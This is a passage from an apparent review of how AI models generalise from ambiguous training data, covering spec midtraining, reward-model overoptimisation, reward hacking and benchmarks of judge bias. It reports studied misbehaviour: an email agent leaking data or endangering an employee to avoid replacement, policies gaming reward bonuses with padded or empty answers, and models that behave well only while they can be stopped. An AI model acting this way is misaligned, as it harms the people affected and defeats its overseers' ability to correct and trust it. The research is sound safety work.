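Developers can also deliberately influence which concept a model learns when the data fit more than one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI raised them. Later training weakened both effects without removing them.

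### Model spec midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that earlier training can determine which of the coinciding concepts a model learns. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns from synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. The model is then fine-tuned on examples of the behaviour.

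For their main illustration, Li and colleagues wrote chat transcripts in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. These preferences fit a general liking for affordable things and a general liking for American things equally well. They could also be just opinions about cheese, with no general value behind them. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

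The copies learned different values. The one trained on the documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas the transcripts did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that had the documents and general instruction training, but no cheese transcripts, showed the values less strongly. The transcripts therefore strengthened a value that they could not have determined on their own.

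The documents are also data in a broad sense, so the experiment shows that evidence can settle which concept is learned without including a case where the concepts differ. Nobody had to write a transcript about an expensive American cheese, but the developers did have to know which value they intended and be able to explain it.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means, and how it might regard its own impermanence calmly, drawing partly on Buddhist philosophy. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary single-turn conversations, with no email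 or tools. For the comparison method, they left out the documents and fine-tuned models on similar conversations that included written reasoning.

| Model | Harmful actions before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the results in the last column. After training on 41 million tokens of the documents (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen2.5-32B also needed only about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to reach a given level of performance.

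The content of the spec mattered too. Li and colleagues started with five bare rules and expanded them by either explaining the values behind each rule or adding many detailed subrules. Both expansions reduced harmful behaviour. Under the bare rules, 20% of Qwen2.5-32B's responses reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. This fell to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. These results would be expected if the documents work by narrowing the possible interpretations, since a rule without its reason leaves several open, much as the cheese transcripts do.

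The advantage may not last under heavier training. On Qwen3-32B, the version with written reasoning caught up when the experimenters raised the number of fine-tuning examples to 80,000. Both methods then brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Li and colleagues say that the method might not scale to large amounts of reasoning training and that harder tests are needed. A capable model might also learn from such documents what behavior its developers hope to see and display it, and low rates of harmful action in a test cannot rule this out.

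### When the effect fades

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months before the cheese experiment, reports mostly negative results. The team started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues had released, one on the same number about misbehaving AI, and one on neither. All three then had reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, but no safety training.

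On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. On conversations less closely related to them, the aligned and misaligned documents mostly gave similar results, and both versions did at least as well as the one with no documents. In one test of concern for human welfare, the version trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better than the one trained on documents about good AI. On agentic tasks, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help later training by making the subject of misalignment more salient.

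These results limit the claims of Tice and colleagues more than those of Li and colleagues. The OpenAI team used stories in which an AI chooses well or badly, while Li and colleagues used explanations of a spec. The later training stages also differed, which may matter more. In the cheese experiment, the fine-tuning data were ambiguous examples of the behaviour that the documents explained. The OpenAI models were then trained on mathematics and code, where there was nothing for the documents to disambiguate. OpenAI lists spec documents, more text and earlier insertion as things still to try.

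The Google DeepMind work on Gemini 3 Flash falls between the two. The team wrote documents describing a world in which Gemini has certain traits, then fine-tuned the model on conversations showing them. Fine-tuning helped on all four safety tests, and the documents helped on most. But the team spent many weeks without a positive result, often because the documents damaged the model's other abilities. Its early models could also list the desired traits when asked and still fail to show them in conversation.

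### Predicting the tie-break

If bias decides which concept a reward model learns when the data do not, developers will want to predict that concept before training. Two papers from late 2026 make some progress on this.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They fine-tuned four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each round of training changed the model's adherence to all 66. One of their two training methods was direct preference optimisation, which turns a language model into an implicit reward model. If $s$ is the rate at which a model acted on a value before training and $s'$ the rate afterwards, their measure of transfer is

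$$G=\begin{cases}(s'-s)/(1-s)&\text{if }s'\ge s,\\ (s'-s)/s&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half the remaining gap to 100%, so $G=0.5$. A score of $G=-1$ means the model has stopped acting on the value entirely.

They then tested whether the similarity of two values, measured before training, predicts the transfer between them. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted it, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the network's patterns of internal activity when it applies the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, but this still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded about 0.89, because transfer from one value to another does not always equal transfer in the other direction. Two values with similar descriptions may therefore be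 represented very differently in the network, and the designers' sense of how a concept naturally extends is a poor guide to how training will extend it.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied how far a behaviour spreads beyond the subject on which a model learned it. A model fine-tuned on dangerous medical advice could have learned to give dangerous medical advice or to give dangerous advice of any kind, and the training data fit both. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rate of dangerous answers on medical questions, $p_{\text{in}}$, and on another subject such as home repairs, $p_{\text{out}}$. Across five models and many training settings, the rates roughly followed

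$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that $\Phi^{-1}$ turns 16%, 50% and 84% into about −1, 0 and 1. With invented values of $\alpha=-1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a model that gives dangerous medical answers half the time would give dangerous repair advice 16% of the time. At 84% on medicine, the figure for repairs would be 31%.

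Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, mostly reduced the spread only by weakening the behaviour itself. Restricting training to certain layers changed the slope of the line relating the spread to the strength of the behaviour. For medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. The same data thus led to a broader or narrower concept depending on which layers were trained. For a second behaviour, excessive flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the flattery spread to new subjects almost in full.

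When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model's results from a line fitted to the other four, the median $R^2$ (the share of variation the prediction explains) was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for dangerous advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a much flatter slope than the rest on one pair of subjects. Fitting the line also requires results from both subjects, so the method cannot make predictions about a kind of situation in which no model has been tested.

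### Grue, quus and the case against proof

Nelson Goodman posed the general problem in a 1955 riddle, which Scholz (2024) sets out with emeralds in *Conceptual Spaces*. For some future time $t$, an object is "grue" if it is green and observed before $t$, or blue and not observed before $t$. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the evidence equally supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two claims predict different colours for emeralds first observed after $t$.

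Saul Kripke posed a version of this problem about rules. He defined "quus" as a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has never added larger numbers has given only answers that fit both plus and quus, and Kripke asked what makes it true that this person meant plus. For a trained network, the weights answer part of the question, because they determine what it would output for 68 and 57. But a system's outputs include its mistakes, so they do not settle which rule it is following and which answers are errors. Theories of what an internal state represents try to answer that.

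There are infinitely many alternatives of this kind. For example, a reward model would fit all the training data perfectly if it scored responses on correctness for prompts up to the length of the longest in training, and on confidence for anything longer.

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that reliable alignment is impossible. Researchers can observe a language model in only a tiny part of the situations it might meet, and for any good rule that fits those observations, infinitely many bad rules fit them too. Arvan compares "tell humans the truth" with a rule of telling the truth until the model gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lying from then on. He holds that no test could have distinguished these rules before that date, and that studying the network's internals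 doesn't help because it yields only more finite evidence. The remaining option, in his view, is to treat AI systems as societies treat people, with policing and incentives.

Although the date has passed, the argument works equally well with any later date. A better objection is that it applies to everything. The evidence that a bridge will hold tomorrow also fits the rule that it holds only until tomorrow, and the evidence that policing works fits a similar rule. If Arvan means that no finite evidence logically guarantees good behaviour, the point is right, but it holds for every empirical claim. The stronger conclusion, that evidence cannot make good behaviour probable, also requires the bad rules, taken together, to be about as likely to result from training as the good one, and counting the rules does not establish that they are.

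### Are learners biased against gerrymandered concepts?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* concludes that training does not pick at random from the functions that fit the training data, because neural networks do well on unseen data. With only 20 unseen yes-or-no questions, over a million different sets of answers are consistent with the training data, and only one gets all 20 right. The paper is replying to a related argument, that training will probably produce schemers (models that behave well in training for the sake of some other goal) because so many different goals would lead a model to behave well in training. By the same reasoning, neural networks should always memorise their training data and fail on anything new.

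Simplicity alone does not explain why "green" is a better bet than "grue", because, as Scholz notes, what counts as simple depends on the language in which one defines the predicates. A speaker who started with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse, would need to mention the time $t$ to define "green". Similarly, the preferred solution in the two-weight example depended on the scale of the inputs. For a particular network, though, design and pretraining fix the language. They make some properties easy to compute and others hard, and a switch at an arbitrary date or prompt length normally requires extra computation that does not improve performance in training.

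The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors offers a geometric test for natural properties. If objects are arranged in a space where distance represents dissimilarity, a natural property occupies a convex region, meaning that anything between two of its members is also a member. Green passes this test, but grue fails when time is one of the dimensions, because its region splits at $t$. Scholz points out that the test cannot identify natural properties by itself, since "not black" is also convex. Scholz's deeper objection is that the test describes how minds sort things but does not explain why sorting them that way leads to true predictions, which would require the categories to match some structure in the world.

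The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, supplies such a structure. It holds that many different learners will converge on the same concepts because only certain compact summaries of the world are good for prediction. To predict what a gear will do to the rest of a machine, one needs to know its angle of rotation and almost nothing about its atoms, and any good predictor should learn this. Consistent with this hypothesis, Liu and colleagues found that the pattern of which values resemble which was very similar across their models, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. But those models had probably all learned from much the same human writing, so the similarity is weak evidence about learners in general.

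David Lewis proposed a parallel idea about language, reference magnetism, which Chalmers examines in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. If several candidates fit the use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural one, meaning the one closest to the fundamental properties of physics. "Plus" would then mean addition and not quaddition. Chalmers doubts that naturalness determines reference independently of speakers' judgements. "Gold" refers to the element and excludes fool's gold, but speakers who know the facts would judge so themselves. If naturalness took priority over their considered judgement, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle instead of the region they mean.

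For a reward model, Chalmers's point suggests that the designers' judgements about cases where the concepts differ determine which concept they intended. Reference magnetism does not predict which concept gradient descent will find.

### Rivals that are natural themselves

These replies work well against grue. But most of the rivals that worry designers are everyday concepts, such as "sounds confident", "is long" and "the annotator approves of it", which need no arbitrary switch. A bias against artificial concepts like grue therefore gives a learner no reason to prefer "correct" to any of them.

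"Approved of" is an especially awkward case. Tracking what people believe and like helps predict what they write and do, so the natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that a good language model will have this concept. It also fits all the training data, because the data record approval, whereas "correct" fits only where the annotators were right. If they make systematic mistakes in 2% of comparisons, "approved of" fits the data better, and the reward model would need a bias towards correctness strong enough to outweigh that evidence to learn "correct" instead.

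Arvan's example is also harder to dismiss in a modified form. A rule that changes at midnight on a given date is contrived, but a model with one constant goal could change its behaviour without any date in its rule. If its developers would forbid that goal, the model could behave well while they were able to stop it, and act differently once it had enough power that they no longer could.

Another objection accepts that natural abstractions exist but denies that they help much with values. Training constantly checks a network's predictions against the world, so it can correct the errors that a poor concept of a tree causes. But the part of the network that assigns value has only the reward signal to fit. Wentworth is likewise more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values are. In the two-weight example, natural abstraction might explain why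 the network has both $a$ and $b$ among its inputs, but it doesn't explain $w_a$ and $w_b$, so a reward model could represent correctness very accurately and still give it a weight of zero.

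## How optimising a reward model pulls the concepts apart

A reward model that has learned a rival concept goes wrong only on separating cases, so the harm it does depends on how many of them it scores. Some appear because users ask new kinds of question or a different language model writes the answers. This is passive shift, since nobody picked the new inputs for their scores. Others appear because a system searches for high-scoring outputs, and the search favours cases the reward model overrates.

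### Passive shift

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took early measurements of passive shift. They tested a reward model on pairs of English summaries, then tested it again after machine-translating the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German. They measured accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

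| Source text (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses harmed the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did, which matters here because an optimiser changes responses. LeVine and colleagues also corrupted the texts by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. As they corrupted the summaries more, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident about summaries that differed only slightly from its training data.

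A drop in a reward model's accuracy on French text does not show that it has followed a rival concept, because it may just handle French badly. Accuracy below 50% is better evidence, because a model that had only lost its ability would still be right half the time. *reWordBench* (2025), a test from Meta, rewrites inputs in ways that should not change the ranking of the answers. Leading reward models lost much of their accuracy on it and sometimes fell well below chance, so something in the new wording must have pushed their scores in the wrong direction.

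The type of reward model also matters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested reward models on mathematics answers with unfamiliar wording. In one comparison, models with a separate scoring layer reached 98.8% accuracy and implicit reward models reached 51.5%. When the subject changed instead of the wording, the implicit models did as well or better. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that scores robots from images. After training only on opening a drawer, its accuracy on pairs fell from 93% to 51% when it scored closing one, largely because it gave varied scores to random movements that had earned almost no reward.

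### How searching for high scores causes shift

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the scores of the reward model in the worked example that gives correctness and confidence a weight of 1.1 each. Suppose also that confidence is a matter of degree, and that it ranged from 0 to 1 in the reward model's training data.

At first, optimisation increases both correctness and confidence. But a correct answer cannot become more correct, so once the policy gets most questions right, it can most easily raise its score by sounding more confident. An answer with a confidence of 1.2 scores higher than the policy's other answers, the policy shifts towards it, and the next batch includes some answers at 1.4. These lie outside the range that annotators judged, and the reward model scores them higher still because it extends a straight line beyond that range. Once confidence reaches 3, a wrong answer scores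 3.3, which is more than the 2.2 given to a correct answer with a confidence of 1.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without training the policy at all. Suppose that 1% of candidate answers are confident falsehoods and that the reward model scores these highest. The system then selects a falsehood of this kind whenever at least one appears among the $n$ candidates, which happens with probability

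$$1-0.99^n.$$

Suppose also that 50% of candidates are correct and 49% are wrong in an ordinary way and get the lowest scores. The selected answer is correct if the candidates include a correct answer and no confident falsehood, which has probability $0.99^n-0.49^n$.

| Candidates $n$ | Selects a confident falsehood | Selects a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 92.8% |
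| 10 | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Quality is highest with six candidates. With more, it falls while the average score of the selected answer keeps rising, so the decline can't be detected from the score. An ordinary accuracy test is little help either, because this reward model scores the correct answer higher in 98% of random pairs with one correct and one wrong answer.

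### A controlled study with simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest controlled study of this process. It uses three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the experimenters used to label the comparisons and check the results.

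They mixed random actions into an expert policy's behaviour at rates from 0% to 100%, which gave them 324 recorded attempts at each task. They labelled all 52,326 possible pairs of attempts, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a new policy on the reward model's scores. The table lists the new policy's number first, followed by the number for a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
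|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the reward model gave the worse policy the higher score. The fault was therefore in the reward model, not in how well the policy optimised it.

In the feeding task, most of the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. There, the distance from spoon to mouth equals the signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance, so it rated a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth (a signed distance of −10 cm) above one that had reached the mouth (0 cm). The new policy therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

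When optimised against the reward model, the Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. The model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach on the recorded attempts. But speed was slightly correlated with true reward in those attempts, and a saliency map, which shows how each input affects the score, revealed a small positive weight on speed. Spinning produced speeds far above those in training, so even this small weight added a great deal to the score.

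Tien and colleagues then removed the inputs that do not affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. This greatly improved the policy in Reacher, where performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these distractors left in. It did not help in the feeding task, because the signed distance comes from the difference between the spoon and mouth positions, which the true reward also uses. Removing the rival concept would therefore also remove the intended one.

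A reward model that fits the training data more closely can still be less accurate once a policy optimises it. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. By this measure, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one in the situations used for reward learning (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it in those that the policy reached during optimisation (0.707 against 0.598). Training on more comparison pairs had mixed effects. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in the feeding task from 6% to 60%. In Reacher, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

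Two attempted fixes also failed. One penalised the policy for leaving the training distribution, but a fixed model calculated the penalty, and the policy apparently learned to exploit that model too. The other added comparisons involving the latest policy's behaviour and retrained, over 50 rounds. The problem largely disappeared in a fourth task, HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. The reward model rated the policy trained on the true reward about as highly as the one trained on the learned reward when it had 7,140 comparisons, and higher when it had 52,326.

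### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation occurs when further optimising a learned reward makes the true result worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the standard early measurements on language models. Because human labels would have been too expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised against the proxies while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

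The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score climbed. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. For best-of-n, the peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance at which quality peaks and the height of the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

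Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any lead in the proxy score is then also a lead in the gold score, so selecting for higher proxy scores still selects better answers. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the search goes on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where greater length always meant higher quality, which keeps rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

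The experiment defined the gold model's verdicts as correct, so its curves leave out any error caused by a gap between what annotators choose and what the designers want.

### Newer measurements on language models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates, and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

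$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

The developer should therefore let $K$ grow only as fast as $\log M$. Optimising beyond that point adds nothing and risks a decline. By this formula, even increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 40%. The theory behind the formula unrealistically assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to that of any other, but the square root of $\log M$ fitted the peaks in the experiments well. Plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well in some of them.

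Other recent work uses generative judges, whose instructions name what the developers want. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with a weaker judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the same policy's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but had little content.

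The stronger judge also makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rose. A bias that changed as the answers changed could, so they also examined the answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a rival concept by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing. In six of eight runs, the policy came to exploit the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell. For each of these runs, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Exploitation began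 at steps 460 and 478 in the two runs with ratios below 0.6, and between steps 68 and 116 in the three with ratios above 0.9. When a rival concept coincides with success, training reinforces both, so the policy has less searching to do. Six runs on one small model are limited evidence for the exact relationship.

The closest real counterpart to the worked example is a legal-reasoning model described in *Better Call Reward* (2026). Its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked had risen from 0.84 to 0.98. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 of the model's answers went from right to wrong over training, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

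One response is to collect new judgements on the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates brought a reward model back into line with an expert model's scores, but the policy overoptimised the updated version within 200 steps every time. That reward model had learned only from numerical scores, and one that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust. The survey also reports that generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict do better than others on validation tests, but often do worse once a policy is optimised against them.

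### When optimisation does no harm

A wrong reward does not always lead to bad behaviour. For instance, adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true quality under other errors may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours.

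A reward model can also track the wrong concept harmlessly if the environment contains no cases where it differs from the right one. Without the 1% of confident falsehoods in the best-of-n example, the chance of selecting a correct answer would be $1-0.5^n$, which only increases with more candidates. Similarly, if a headrest kept the spoon from passing the person's face, the signed and true distances would agree everywhere the robot could reach, so this mistake would do no harm.

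Protection is weaker when the cases that separate the two concepts are merely rare. In two of the eight runs by Wang and colleagues, the policy never exploited the bonus, probably because the rewarded feature hardly ever appeared in answers to that kind of question. The bonus was still there, and the policy might have found it with longer training or more exploration.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how an agent's capability affects what happens when its reward is misspecified. In the model, an agent that acts at random is safe because it lacks the skill to bring about extreme outcomes. Optimising the misspecified reward slightly can even give better results than acting at random. But a very capable agent finds the attainable outcome that scores highest, and under the paper's conditions that outcome is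 probably disastrous unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what the designers want.

The amount needed grows as $1/p$, where $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $p$ is one in a million, specifying a single safe outcome helps little because the agent can almost never reach it, and the reward has to be right about roughly a million alternatives. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. They argue that the requirement would still be prohibitive if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. Their theorems do not cover a reward model that had learned a concept such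 as "nobody gets hurt" and so could also generalise between groups.

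## Tests that show which concept a model responds to

Optimisation reveals a rival concept by producing cases that the reward model scores wrongly, often after the policy has already learned to exploit them. A developer can also write such cases deliberately and score them before training any policy. To test whether the model responds to confidence rather than correctness, for example, the developer writes some answers that are confident but wrong and others that are correct but unconfident, keeps them otherwise as similar as possible, and compares their scores.

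One such pair, with a correct but hesitant answer and a wrong but confident one, would distinguish all three models in the worked example's table, even though they fit the training data equally well.

The tester has to choose the rival concept first because it determines what to vary and what to keep fixed. For example, a hesitant answer is usually a little longer than a confident one, so a reward model might give it a lower score because of its length. The tester can rule this out by padding the confident answer to the same length. The low score could also mean that the model can't tell which answer is correct, so the tester should check that the model ranks the correct answer higher when both have the same tone.

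If the reward model ranks the correct answer higher in all of 100 pairs that separate correctness from confidence, it does not reward confidence alone, at least on questions like these. It could still fail on about 3% of similar pairs, since a model with that failure rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100}\approx0.05$). An optimiser would search for those failures. The result also gives no evidence about other concepts that the pairs did not separate from correctness. If every correct answer in the test also agreed with the user's opinion, a model that rewarded agreement would pass too.

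### Moving the coin

The standard example for policies is CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues separated "get the coin" from "go right" by moving the coin. They counted an agent that died or got stuck as lacking skill, and an agent that missed the coin but still reached the end of the level as pursuing a different goal.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident, so the experimenters calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with coins on the right missed the coin less often than this baseline implies, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misses, and raising that share reduced them further.

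Variation helped more slowly in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. The experimenters placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied its size. As the region grew, the agent did better on fully random mazes, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. When the cheese is a few squares from the corner, an agent that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese, so such levels hardly separate the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. A few levels that separate the goals widely may be more useful than many levels like these.

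Moving the coin does not show whether the CoinRun agent was following "go right" or "go to the wall". These goals also coincided in training, because the coin was next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right".

The agent also had a critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy and the critic had trained together on the same levels and rewards, yet they responded to different concepts. Testing a reward model therefore can't replace testing the policy that learns from it.

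Some separating tests have no right answer unless the designers specify which concept they intended. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This shows that colour mattered more than shape, but the choice was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to collect lines.

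### GENIES and the persona hypothesis

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested language-model reward models against many rival concepts at once. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with one data set for training and another for testing. Some test sets were just very different from the training data. Others were designed to separate following an instruction from a particular rival concept.

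The paper's main reward model, built on LLaMA-30B, often did well when the test data merely differed from the training data. For example, after training only on Python programming, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. It did much worse on tests that separated concepts that had coincided in training. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it favoured blatantly disobedient answers when the prompt offered \$100 for disobeying. When the instructions asked for a wrong answer, it still favoured accurate ones.

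Clymer and colleagues also trained copies of the model on up to 650 examples of each test task, removing misleading cues where necessary. These copies were nearly always right on most tasks, so the original model mostly had the ability to judge the answers but rewarded something else.

The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 varied shifts between training and test data on which standard fine-tuning generalised poorly. The best of seven methods, which scores answers along a direction in the network's internal activity, was still near or below chance on 6 of them. Because the selection favoured hard cases, these results don't estimate how often reward models fail in general. They do show again that accuracy on data like the training data is a poor guide to how a model generalises. When training and test data came from the same source, standard fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy and the best method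 86%, but on the 15 shifts standard fine-tuning improved on the untuned model by only a third as much as the best method did.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned to favour a persona typical of the people who write internet text, instead of checking whether an answer follows the instruction. Such a person might well break a pointless rule for \$100. Clymer's team compared the LLaMA-30B reward model with a crude rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable under the untuned language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but was right on only 66%.

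The reward model probably had not learned predictability itself, though. If it had, reward models trained on data where the rule worked well should have shared more of the rule's mistakes, but this relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues propose instead that fine-tuning picks up features common in pretraining data, such as an agreeable manner, but they call their evidence for this weak. In their experiments, larger models did no better on average on the tests that separate the concepts.

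### Current tests of reward models

Test sets can also contain coincidences. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test, every preferred solution gives its final answer in a box and every rejected one gives it under a heading. When *reWordBench* swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A reward model that relied on format alone would have dropped to 0%, so the models had learned much more than format, but the format had inflated their original scores. *reWordBench* makes 28 kinds of change to RewardBench. Of the seven classifier models, the one that was most accurate on the original questions lost first place under 18 of these changes.

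Several benchmarks now consist mainly of cases that separate two concepts. The hard setting of RM-Bench pairs a better answer in a plain style with a worse one in a more elaborate style. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses this setting together with Arena-StyleConflict, a set of real preference pairs in which style and the human verdict favor different answers.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 possible rivals, including length, assertiveness, flattery and citations of authorities. For each rival, the researchers started with 500 human-labelled pairs and added the misleading cue, for instance by attributing a false claim to an invented book. A strong model then checked that the better answer was still better. To separate bias from ignorance, the researchers measured bias only on pairs that the judge had ranked correctly before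 they added the cue. The 18 judges they tested, including 7 scalar reward models, had significant biases that varied a good deal from judge to judge.

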